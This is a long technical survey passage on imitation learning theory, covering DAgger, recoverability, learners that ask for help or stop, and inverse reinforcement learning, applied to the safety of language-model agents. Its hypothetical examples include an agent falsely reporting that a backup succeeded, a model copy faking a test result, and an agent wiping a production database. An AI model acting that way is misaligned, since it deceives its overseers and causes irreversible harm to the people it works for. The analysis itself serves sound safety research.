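A robot's actions are usually continuous, such as joint angles, and error can then grow much faster than quadratically. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a cloned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows like 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

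Foster and colleagues' argument doesn't help because it counts any disagreement as a failure. A learner that estimates an angle to within a thousandth of a degree still counts as wrong every time, so p is 1.

The result is surprising because it applies to systems in which disturbances die away quickly, with or without the demonstrator's control. In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems and can't tell from the demonstrations which it is. Each system has its own demonstrator, whose policy keeps that system stable but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the demonstrator. The learner's small errors will compound in one of the systems whatever else it does.

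The theorem covers smooth policies that depend only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. It need not hold for more complicated policies. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable without control, no algorithm that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in every case. Learning from demonstrations that are spread out enough around the usual path does avoid it.

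*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) analyses two remedies that robotics engineers already use. In action chunking, the policy plans several actions and carries them out before observing the state again. If the system is stable by itself, this keeps errors from growing exponentially, because the policy reacts to its own errors less often and the system has time to settle. If the system isn't stable by itself, engineers can add random noise to the demonstrator's actions while recording. The demonstrator then has to correct the disturbances, so the recordings contain examples of recovery. ALVINN's shifted road images served the same purpose. In a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that question the demonstrator repeatedly.

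Chunking may help real robots mainly by compensating for their policies' limited memory. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, point out that human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while many robot policies see only the last frame or two. This is a form of misspecification, and carrying out a longer plan partly makes up for the missing memory. Most of the benefit of long chunks vanished when Zeng and colleagues used demonstrators that relied only on the current state, and also when they gave the policies a long enough memory. Compounding errors mattered too, but less.

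Exponential growth of this kind is not expected in language models, because tokens are discrete. Simchowitz and colleagues note that errors in discrete problems compound at most polynomially in the horizon.

### Which regime a language model is in

A language model that copies people shares several features with the cases where quadratic growth disappears. It uses the same weights at every step and can read the whole transcript, so it doesn't have the short memory of Zeng and colleagues' robots. On a short, familiar request, it may match its demonstrators so closely that misspecification hardly matters.

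Realizability is much less plausible on long tasks, because people act on information that the transcript leaves out. An engineer who deletes a directory may have asked a colleague whether anyone still needs it. From transcripts alone, a model can learn how often engineers delete such directories, but not when it was safe. A larger model would still lack the missing conversation. When the demonstrator is a stronger language model, there may be no hidden conversation, but Rohatgi and colleagues list distillation from a powerful teacher into a weaker student as another source of misspecification.

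Whether the case is Goldilocks or hard then depends on coverage. Pretraining text is full of bugs, corrections and apologies, so it contains many examples of people recovering from mistakes. Fine-tuning data probably contains fewer, since developers select it for good conduct. Some states have no human precedent, so nobody has written down what to do in them. For example, a model might run 4,000 commands in a morning and then discover that another copy of itself faked a test result.

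Even for ordinary mistakes, the Goldilocks bound helps little. The state is the entire text so far, so C compares the probabilities of exact texts. If the learner gives each token of some text a probability 1% higher than the demonstrator does, then after 1,000 tokens the learner is 21,000 times as likely to have produced that text. C is then so large that the bound returns to εH². *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for models that learn single steps and then must chain them. Its bound includes the dependence on length in a coverage factor, and the paper proves that no bound without that dependence holds in general.

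If language models recover from their mistakes in practice, they do so by generalizing from similar situations, which a comparison of exact texts ignores. Most plausibly, a model that copies people is misspecified on long tasks. It is near the Goldilocks regime for everyday slips, which people make and fix all the time, and in the hard regime for conduct in situations that only an AI agent gets into. Researchers have to measure how fast its errors actually grow.

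### What a regret bound is worth as a safety guarantee

Suppose all of Foster and colleagues' conditions hold and a developer has the 16,000 demonstrations from the earlier example. If a task is worth at most 1, the regret is at most 0.01. That bound is reassuring for ordinary failures.

Suppose that the agent could also wipe out a company's records, a loss of 1,000,000. R is then about 1,000,000, and the same demonstrations guarantee only that the regret is below 10,000 per task, which is useless when a task is worth 1. Bringing the bound back to 0.01 would take 16 billion demonstrations. Even that bound would allow one such disaster in every 100 million tasks.

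A rare situation may not appear in the demonstrations. If only one task in 100,000 calls for a particular precaution, there is an 85% chance that none of the 16,000 recordings shows it. The bound still holds, because mishandling such a rare task adds little to the average unless the mistake does enormous harm.

Low average regret also gives poor protection against people who want the agent to fail. An agent with a regret of 0.01 could fail completely on 1% of requests and never fail on the others. An attacker who finds one of those requests can send it every time. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the demonstrated ones.

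No one can yet calculate a useful bound for a real language model either. A model with 4 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, belongs to a class of about 2 to the power of 64 billion candidates. For that class, log|Π| is about 44 billion, so the developer would need some 350 billion demonstrations before the bound fell below R. Counting every setting of the weights is a crude way to measure complexity, but Foster and colleagues list finding a better measure for general policy classes as an open problem. The developer would also have to know that the problem was realizable.

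R is the only term in the bound that a developer can reduce without better imitation. If backups that the agent can't delete cut the cost of a wiped database from 1,000,000 to 100, the number of demonstrations needed for a regret of 0.01 falls from 16 billion to 1.6 million.

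## Theory of correcting the learner in states it reaches itself

In the hard regime that Spencer and colleagues describe, more recordings don't help, because the demonstrator never visits the states where the learner gets into trouble. If the learner is allowed to act, it reaches those states itself, and the demonstrator can then label them. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), and much of the later work on interactive imitation builds on it.

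### How DAgger works

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task. At each step the demonstrator may choose the action instead, with a probability β that the engineer lowers from round to round.
3. The demonstrator labels every state in the new trajectories with the action it would have taken there.
4. The engineer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
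5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for N rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Labelling a run doesn't change it. If the learner steers towards the edge of the road, it carries on to the edge, and the labels record how to steer back from each point on the way. The mixture in step 2 is optional, but it can help because the first policies are poor and spend much of their time in states that a better policy would never reach.

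Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, with about 1,000 labelled images per round. After 5 rounds the policy almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. Cloning didn't improve with more laps of a person's driving. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but later policies learned how to get free by training on labels from those moments.

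### The link to online learning

DAgger's guarantee comes from the theory of online learning, where a learner chooses a policy in each round and only then finds out how that round scores policies. The scoring can change arbitrarily between rounds. An algorithm is called "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight:

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ, with γ shrinking to 0 as N grows

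Here πᵢ is the policy used in round i and ℓᵢ is that round's loss. "Regret" in this name compares the learner with the best fixed policy in its class, but elsewhere with the demonstrator.

Ross and colleagues let ℓᵢ(π) be the rate at which π disagrees with the demonstrator in the states that πᵢ visited. ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is therefore πᵢ's error rate in the states it visits itself, which held-out recordings can't measure. If some policy in the class has a loss of ε* on all the collected states, the average of these error rates is at most ε* + γ, so at least one of the N policies has an error rate within that bound. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm for suitable losses, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to H.

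The guarantee depends on ε*. If no policy in the class can match the demonstrator both on the usual path and in the unfamiliar states the learner reaches, more rounds won't reduce the error.

### Recoverability

To turn an error rate into regret, one has to know what an error costs. If the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards, it costs at most μ, the constant from the Goldilocks bound, which theorists call recoverability. Ross and colleagues imagine handing over control partway through the task:

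1. The learner takes the first t steps and the demonstrator takes the rest. With t = 0 this earns the demonstrator's reward, and with t = H it earns the learner's.
2. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the learner chooses a different action at that step. The loss is then at most μ, because the demonstrator takes over straight away.
3. Over all H steps, the expected number of such errors is Hε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states. Therefore

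regret ≤ μHε

Unlike in the εH² proof, ε here also covers the states after the first error, so each error pays only for its own damage.

A simple case shows how ε shrinks with data. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and is one of |Π| candidates. The learner always takes the action most popular among the candidates that agree with every label so far. After each run, the demonstrator labels one randomly chosen state from it. If the learner was wrong there, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, and they drop out. This can happen at most log₂|Π| times, so over n runs the expected error rate averages at most log₂|Π|/n, and

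regret ≤ μH × log₂|Π|/n

Foster and colleagues bound DAgger's regret at the same order, μH·log|Π|/n, where n counts trajectories that the learner produced and the demonstrator labelled. If the demonstrator can undo any mistake within a few steps, μ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with H. If one mistake can lose the reward of every remaining step, μ can be as large as H, and the bound then grows as H², like the older bound for cloning.

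μ may be only a few turns for an agent that edits code under version control, because a competent engineer can revert a bad edit in that time. But no demonstrator can restore the only copy of a deleted database or be sure of recovering money sent to a fraudster. μ is a maximum over all the actions available in the states the learner reaches, so adding a payment tool to an otherwise harmless set of tools can raise μ for the whole task.

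The handover proof also allows regret to be calculated from the frequency and cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake costing 1 in one turn out of 100, and an irreversible mistake costing 1,000 in one turn out of 100,000. Over 1,000 turns, each kind costs 10 on average, so regret is about 20, while μHε is about 10,000. More labels can make the irreversible mistake rarer, and holding payments for a day so that someone can cancel them reduces its cost.

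Like the effective horizon, μ can be small for task completion but large for confidentiality, as in the example of the customer's file posted to a public page.

### Labelling actions with their cost

DAgger treats every disagreement between the learner and the demonstrator alike. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes how this can fail for a car driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the demonstrator keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A policy that drives off immediately could therefore have the lowest error rate.

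The AggreVaTe algorithm (Aggregate Values to Imitate) replaces the action label with a cost. The learner performs the task up to a randomly chosen step and tries some action there, and the demonstrator takes over and finishes. The total cost from that step onwards becomes the label for that action in that state, and the next policy learns to choose actions with low costs. With enough rounds, regret is at most H times the average excess cost per step of the best policy in the class on the collected data. The bound has no separate factor of μ because the labels already include how bad each mistake is.

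This information is hard to collect. Each run labels only one action, and someone must be able to observe the cost, which ordinary imitation doesn't require. Learning by trial that the cliff is dangerous requires driving off it, although Ross and Bagnell also allow the demonstrator to estimate the cost.

AggreVaTe has a failure case of its own. Suppose a short, narrow road runs between two cliffs and a longer road is safe. The demonstrator drives the narrow road quickly and well, so the labels favor that road, and the learner turns onto it but can't drive it. A small language model trained on a stronger model's chances of success could make the same mistake by adopting plans that only the stronger model can carry out. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that a learner's ability to exploit queries about the demonstrator's values depends crucially on realizability, meaning whether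 the learner's policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.

### Whether interaction saves any work

Foster and colleagues show that no interactive method can improve on cloning's regret of order R·log|Π|/n for every policy class, which casts doubt on how much interaction helps. If the reward per step is at most 1, R is at most H, so DAgger's bound is better only if μ is well below 1.

In the earlier example of 2.4 million candidates and 16,000 trajectories, with H = R = 1,000 and μ = 1, the elimination argument for cloning limits regret to about 1.2 with 99% probability. The voting learner makes at most 21 labelled mistakes, which limits its average regret to about 1.3. Interaction therefore does not improve the regret bound for the same number of trajectories, but the voting learner used only 16,000 labels, while cloning used 16 million, one for each state.

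*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) therefore counts labelled states instead of trajectories. Its algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in one random state and updates the policy immediately. The regret is of order μH·log|Π|/N, where N is now the number of labels. In the table, L is log|Π|, and an interactive label counts the same as a recorded one.

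| What the developer pays for | Cloning | Interactive imitation |
|---|---|---|
| n trajectories, shared parameters | RL/n | μHL/n |
| n trajectories, separate parameters for each step | RL/n | μL/n |
| N labelled states, shared parameters | RHL/N | μHL/N |

An interactive label may well cost more than a recorded one, since the demonstrator must make sense of an unfamiliar situation. If it costs c times as much, STAGGER has the better guarantee when c is much smaller than R/μ. In the example, R/μ is 1,000. For a coding agent whose only reward is a 1 for success at the end, R = 1. If no wrong action lowers a strong demonstrator's chance of success by more than 2 percentage points, R/μ is 50. If even one available action makes success impossible, R/μ can fall to 1, and the guaranteed gain disappears.

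In four simulated robot-control tasks with a horizon of 1,000, Li and Zhang found that STAGGER often matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, though the gain was smaller on the easier tasks. Their theory assumes a deterministic demonstrator and a realizable problem. It also leaves out the burden of running the learner, although STAGGER needs a new run for every label. For an agent whose runs take hours or affect real accounts, those runs could be the main burden.

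WARM-STAGGER starts from recorded demonstrations and then collects labels. Li and Zhang use another cliff problem to show why this can be better than using either demonstrations or labels alone. The demonstrator usually drives along the edge, where any mistake is fatal, and sometimes moves to a safe slope. A mistake on the slope leads to a rest area that the demonstrator never enters. Cloning learns to drive along the edge but never learns how to leave the rest area. STAGGER could learn to leave it, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff before they get there. WARM-STAGGER learns to drive along the edge from the recordings, so it needs only a few labels to learn how to leave the rest area.

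Interaction can also help for reasons that have little to do with the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but any first action is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning has to learn the whole pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin, Foster and colleagues (2026) develop this into a general result. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a model class that can represent the demonstrator's value function, which gives the expected total reward after each action if the demonstrator acts from then on. This function can be much simpler than the demonstrator's policy. For instance, a person's choice between "Hello" and "Hi" is part of the policy, but it doesn't change the value function if the greeting has no effect on the reward.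 Viano and colleagues prove that learners restricted to recordings can't exploit this simplicity without further assumptions. In their experiments, OVI's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the demonstrator's, as it often is in distillation.

OVI's guarantee about conduct is weaker than the one from matching whole trajectories, because it covers only rewards whose value functions are in the chosen class rather than every possible score. In theory, OVI can also need many queries, since halving the permitted regret multiplies the bound on their number by 16.

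### Learners that ask for help

DAgger queries the demonstrator about every state the learner reaches, even ones it has mastered. Several variants query only when the learner seems uncertain, for example when separately trained copies of the policy disagree. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that, on a simulated double pendulum, DAgger and a selective method both reached the demonstrator's level after starting from the same 1,000 demonstrated states, but DAgger used about 15,500 queries and the selective method about 250.

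These experiments restart the task after a failure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses a learner that never gets a restart. The learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well they fit the demonstrator's past actions. At each step, it finds the lowest probability that any of the highest-weighted models assigns to each action. It takes each action with that probability, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator what to do.

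Suppose one model assigns 70% to "issue a refund" and 30% to "wait", while another assigns 50% to each. The learner issues the refund with probability 50%, waits with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator to choose with probability 20%. As long as the true model is among those consulted, the learner's own probability of taking an action never exceeds the demonstrator's, so it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take.

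Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true model always remains among those the learner consults, and that the learner asks the demonstrator for help less and less often. They also prove that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely if the demonstrator were acting remains unlikely when the learner acts. In their toy example, a learner with about half a million candidate models recommends restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

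The proven bounds are far weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking the demonstrator in the toy example is bounded by about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although that sum can't exceed the number of steps. The theorem about unlikely events gives no information unless the probability of the demonstrator causing the event is below roughly e^(−6×10¹⁹). In practice, the guarantee therefore covers only things the demonstrator would never do, and offers no useful protection against something a careless engineer does once in a million tasks. It also requires realizability, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often infeasible, and a good choice of how many models to consult.

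*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why a learner needs some outside help. If one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, a learner with no other information can't tell which is which, and it can't undo its choice after trying one. The paper's learner asks a mentor when a state is unlike those it has seen before. Both its total regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps, even though some mistakes are irreversible.

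The main assumption is a usable measure of similarity between states, so that what the learner knows about one state carries over to nearby ones. The guarantee weakens quickly as states become more complicated. If it takes ten numbers to describe a state, average regret per step falls in proportion to T^(−1/22), where T is the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes 10²² times as many steps. It's also unclear how to measure similarity between an agent's transcripts, since two transcripts may differ by one digit in an account number and require opposite actions.

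### Learners that stop

A learner can still stop when there is nobody to ask during the task. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies a learner trained in one environment and used in another where actions may have different effects. The learner has full demonstrations from the first environment. From the second, it has only the states the demonstrator passed through, like dashcam footage without the steering angles.

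The SeqRejectron algorithm chooses policies that fit the demonstrations, using one to act and a small set of others as validators. In the deterministic version, the learner stops at the first state where any validator would act differently, because the demonstrations do not determine what to do there. The footage helps to choose validators that disagree with the acting policy in the right states. With order log|Π|/ε² trajectories of each kind, the learner stops in at most a fraction ε of tasks in the training environment. In the new environment, its regret before stopping is at most ε times the largest total cost. Neither bound depends directly on the horizon.

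Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in which the demonstrator took over after each stop. When they made a simulated pendulum 40% heavier, this method closed 99.8% of the gap between the cloned policy and the demonstrator, and it stopped in only 2.4% of tasks in the original environment. For a two-legged walker with weakened motors, it closed 51% of the gap. It closed only 16% when the validators were retrained copies of the walker's policy, which suggests that systems relying on similar models to catch each other's errors may miss many of them. In four of the five environments, a simple vote among policies worked about as well as the full algorithm.

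The learner can also stop too late. After a single shove at the start, handing over control didn't help the walker, because the later states looked familiar. In one version of Space Invaders, a late handover did worse than letting the cloned policy continue. The basic guarantee counts only what goes wrong before the learner stops, so an agent that halts after moving half of a company's records to a new database could satisfy it. The theory also doesn't limit how often the learner stops in the new environment, and a large change could make it stop nearly every time.

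### The labeller and the place to practise

All the methods that use labels assume that the demonstrator knows what to do in states it would never have reached. This was nearly true in the Mario experiment, because the demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. People find labelling harder. Spencer and colleagues point out that a person labelling a robot's actions has to give quick commands without seeing their effects.

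*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared labellers with different amounts of information and found that DAgger brought substantial gains mainly when the labeller had full information. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise concludes that collecting corrections helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. A labeller correcting a software agent may have to read 300 turns of the agent's reasoning before choosing the next command. If the agent wrongly reported in turn 40 that a backup had succeeded, a labeller who believes the transcript may approve a deletion they would have rejected after checking the backup.

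DAgger also needs a setting where the learner can safely make mistakes. *ASkDAgger* (2025) notes that DAgger can be unsafe because it runs the novice policy while that policy is still learning. The racing game put the kart back in the middle of the track after every fall. Engineers can similarly restore a coding agent's files from a copy, but they can't take back an email that a customer has read. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client and whose clients are too varied to simulate.

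A simulated office with invented customers would be safe, but any difference from the real office leaves a coverage gap. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations after deployment. If so, they need someone to ask for help while they do real work.

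## Theory of inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning needs only recordings, whereas interactive imitation needs a demonstrator who can say what to do in unfamiliar situations. It looks for a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward by letting the policy act. For example, if an engineer's repairs suggest that passing tests and small changes are valuable, an agent rewarded for both could learn to undo a bad edit, even if no recording contains one.

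*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) distinguishes two purposes for an inferred reward. A reward used for imitation only has to help with training, but one used to learn what someone wants has to be correct.

### A game between rewards and policies

Most methods treat the problem as a game. One player, the critic, picks a reward function f from some class, looking for one on which the demonstrator beats the learner. The other player improves the policy π to close the gap. If J(π, f) is the expected total of f when π acts, the critic tries to maximize, and the learner to minimize,

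J(demonstrator, f) − J(π, f)

If the learner's car spends more time near the verge than the human driver's did, the critic can pick a reward that penalizes being near the verge, and the learner then practises staying away from it. Training continues until the critic can't find a reward under which the human scores much higher than the learner.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) treat the unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from the lane centre. A learner whose average features match the demonstrator's therefore earns the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Early methods also assumed that the demonstrator acts optimally. But *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward that is the same everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The maximum-entropy method of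 Ziebart and colleagues (2008) instead assumes that the demonstrator takes worse actions too, but less often the worse they are. A constant reward would then predict behaviour as random as possible, which would not match the recordings.

In 2016 Ho and Ermon replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Such methods are called adversarial imitation learning.

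### Why the gap grows linearly

*Of Moments and Matching* proves that a learner that plays this game well avoids quadratic growth. Suppose that every reward in the class is between 0 and 1 per step, and that training stops when the demonstrator outscores the learner by at most ε per step under each one. This gap in reward is measured on the learner's own runs.

1. Over H steps, the demonstrator leads by at most εH on every reward in the class.
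2. The true reward belongs to the class, so the demonstrator leads by at most εH on that one too.
3. The lead on the true reward is the regret. Therefore

regret ≤ εH

Nobody has to find out which reward is the true one.

The proof is short because the hard part is making this ε small. In the three-row grid of Swamy and colleagues, where an early slip leaves the learner in the bottom row to the end, the learner's error averaged 0.001 per step over 100 steps in the demonstrator's states. On its own runs, the gap in reward is 0.099 per step, because a tenth of the runs lose the reward for 99 steps. The first figure gives a bound of εH² = 10, and the second gives a bound of εH = 9.9, which is the actual loss. The bounds are nearly equal for this learner, but training on the second figure counts all the reward lost after the slip.

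*Of Moments and Matching* proves that no general bound can be better than order εH² for methods that compare actions only in the demonstrator's states, such as behavioural cloning. These methods get no information about what an action leads to, so they must score each action by all the reward that might follow, which can be as much as H.

The guarantee covers only rewards in the critic's class, so the choice of class matters. In one of the paper's experiments, a drone flies through a forest, and the demonstrator passes trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A learner that matches the average action flies straight into a tree, as does DAgger. A learner gets through when the critic's class lets it concentrate on swerving away from trees in either direction. Similarly, if no reward in the class depends on whether an agent reads private files, the guarantee places no limit on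 how often the agent reads them.

The gap must be small for the demonstrator's behaviour in general, not only on the recordings. In the tabular setting, Xu and colleagues bound the adversarial method's regret from having only n demonstrations at order H√(SA/n), ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Cloning's bound is SH²/n, which grows faster with H but shrinks faster with n. With H = 1,000 steps and ten times as many states as actions, cloning has the smaller bound once there are more than about 10 million demonstrations. With fewer, the adversarial method has the better guarantee because practice in the environment makes up for the missing demonstrations.

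### What the practice costs

The learner needs an environment or an accurate simulator to practise in, and it must solve a new reinforcement-learning problem for every new reward. If each of 50 steps offers two actions and each sequence leads somewhere different, there are about 10¹⁵ possible trajectories, but a learner that only has to choose the right action at each point on the demonstrator's path faces just 100 options. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case, standard inverse reinforcement learning needs a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon, even to get within half of the best possible reward.

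*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes starting the learner's practice from states in the recordings. One of its algorithms begins with the last step, H. It places the learner where the demonstrator was at that step and trains a policy for it, then does the same for step H − 1, and so on back to the first step. The learner no longer has to find the good states by itself, and the number of interactions it needs becomes polynomial in H.

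However, the regret bound is again of order εH², and an example shows that it can't be improved in general. As with cloning, an early mistake can lead the learner to states it has not trained on.

The method can still beat cloning, because the learner sees what happens after each action. Suppose that in the three-row grid the policy for step 2 sometimes moves down and the later policies go straight. When training reaches step 1, the learner finds through trial runs that it should move up first, since a slip at step 2 then leads only to the middle row. It loses nothing, while a cloned policy goes straight at step 1, as the demonstrator did, and loses 9.9. Swamy and colleagues also propose a compromise called FILTER, which mixes starts from the recordings with ordinary starts. On simulated robot-control tasks, it learned more efficiently than standard inverse reinforcement learning.

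### When the learner can't do what the demonstrator does

Starting from the demonstrator's states is also less useful when the problem is misspecified. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get there, so practising the second half doesn't help it. A robot arm may instead be able to bring a peg close to a hole as a person would, but lack the sense of touch needed to push it in.

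With enough computation, misspecification need not be ruinous. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm, STILE, that compares candidates by how often they visit each state and take each action there. Its guarantee is

regret ≤ 3 × effective horizon × distance of the closest candidate + sampling error

where the distance adds up the differences between the candidate's and the demonstrator's frequencies. The growth is linear, and the factor of 3 doesn't depend on the horizon. But STILE needs to know exactly how the environment responds to actions, and running a tournament among all the policies a neural network can represent is impractical.

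For practical methods, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that starting from demonstrated states still avoids quadratic growth in error if the learner's class allows good enough improvements from those states under every reward in the critic's class. They also recommend starting from a wider range of states, including ones that the best policy available to the learner would visit. That policy isn't known in advance, but recordings of less skilled behaviour may pass through similar states. In their simulated control and walking tasks, such recordings helped when they covered those states better than the demonstrations did. A small language model learning from a stronger one may be in a similar position, since starting partway through the stronger model's repair is poor practice if the small model would never reach that point itself.

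### Many rewards for the same behaviour

The linear bound holds even if the critic's final reward is meaningless, because the bound concerns only how the learner behaves in the environment where it practised. The reward's meaning matters when a developer reuses the reward elsewhere.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment. Three kinds of change to a reward preserve the ranking. The first multiplies the reward by a positive constant. The second, potential shaping, adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving. For example, adding 5 points for opening a file and subtracting 5 for closing it does not change the ranking if every file is closed by the end of the task. The third redistributes reward among the possible results of an action without changing the average, and it also allows any reward for results that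 never occur.

The last point matters most for safety. If engineers make their recordings on a system with no access to the production database, the recordings are perfectly consistent with a reward that gives a million points for wiping that database. An agent given that reward and wider access would have a reason to wipe it.

Ambiguity is sometimes helpful. Adversarial training that starts from a cloned policy often makes the policy worse at first, and Xu and colleagues trace this to the critic's reward, which starts out random. They prove that an initial reward needn't be the true one to fix this. A shaped version will do, and the demonstrator's log probabilities are one. Under the maximum-entropy model, the log probability of an action is Q − V, where V is the value of the current state and Q is the action's reward r plus the expected value of the next state. Therefore

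log probability = r + (expected value of next state) − (value of current state)

Over a whole task, the values cancel on average except for the one at the start, which no policy can change. One round of cloning can therefore supply both a starting policy and a starting reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) similarly shows that supervised fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and recovers a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model. On-policy distillation can be read the same way, except that it uses the teacher's log probabilities as the reward instead of inferring one. However, a cloned model's log probabilities are least reliable in situations the recordings never covered, where the learner most needs guidance.

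The learner needs demonstrations from more than one environment to find a reward that remains correct in new ones. Suppose a courier always turns left at a junction, and the depot is on the left. A reward for turning left and a reward for reaching the depot explain this equally well, but if the roads are swapped so that the depot is on the right, the courier's next turn shows which reward is correct. Earlier research had established that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) adds a method for choosing the environments.

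Their learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate is reliable. It then repeatedly chooses the environment whose demonstrations would give the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, a policy trained on the estimated reward falls short by order 1/n in the worst of these environments, ignoring logarithmic factors, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

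The guarantee for environments outside the available set includes an error that more demonstrations can't remove. If none of the available environments lets the agent near a production database, the value of that database stays unknown. Villin and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with a known degree of randomness. The amount of information needed before the second phase can start grows with the fourth power of the horizon. These conditions are hard to meet for an agent that works in text, but the advice to record demonstrators under varied permissions and tools doesn't depend on them.

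### Wrong models of human error

Inferring a reward from demonstrations requires a model of how the demonstrator's wishes lead to actions. Skalse and Abate list three common models, none of which fits real people. The demonstrator may act optimally, follow the maximum-entropy model, or be "Boltzmann rational", choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the best total reward obtainable after the action and β measures how consistent the demonstrator is.

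Suppose that an engineer wants to check the backup before every migration but forgets in 73% of cases. The Boltzmann model treats the forgetting as a preference. With β = 1, it infers that skipping the check is worth about one point more than doing it, because the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. An agent that maximizes this reward will skip the check every time, whereas a cloned agent, or a learner that only matched the demonstrator's behaviour in the game, would skip it about 73% of the time.

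Some wrong models are harmless. If the engineer is twice as consistent as the model assumes, the inferred reward is twice as large, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that, provided the model can account for the behaviour at all, the inference is safe only if the person behaves as the model would predict for a reward equivalent to the true one. The forgetful engineer fails this test because the model would predict the same behaviour for someone who dislikes checking.

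One could try to learn the pattern of human error from data as well, an approach that Armstrong and Mindermann examined. But behaviour alone doesn't show which actions are errors and which reflect what the person wants. Someone who perfectly maximizes a reward acts like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative, so the same recordings support opposite conclusions about the person's wishes. More recordings don't help, so the learner needs an assumption from elsewhere, such as the engineer's statement that forgetting the check is a mistake.

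### Why a learned reward can help a language model

For language models, it is also unclear why learning a reward first should help. A reward model can't contain more information than the dataset it was trained on, and the text that a policy generates while training on that reward adds no new human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that if the reward class and the policy class are equally expressive and training is exact, learning a reward and then optimizing it produces the same policy as fitting the policy to the data directly. They study mainly preference data, but argue that similar reasoning applies to demonstrations. They also doubt that the usual argument about recovering from mistakes applies to ordinary text generation, because a model can't delete a token it has written.

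Yet training a reward model first works better in practice. In their experiments, language models learned to write summaries from pairs of summaries that people had compared. One version trained directly on the pairs. In the other, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each text, and the language model trained on the best and worst of them. Both versions used the same training algorithm, and the second led by 10 to 12 percentage points in how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries.

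The explanation that held up best in their tests is that judging behavior is often simpler than producing it. In a maze, for example, a reward only has to rank reaching the exit without going through walls above anything else, while a policy has to specify which way to turn in every cell. A simple reward takes less data to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are good for some simple reward.

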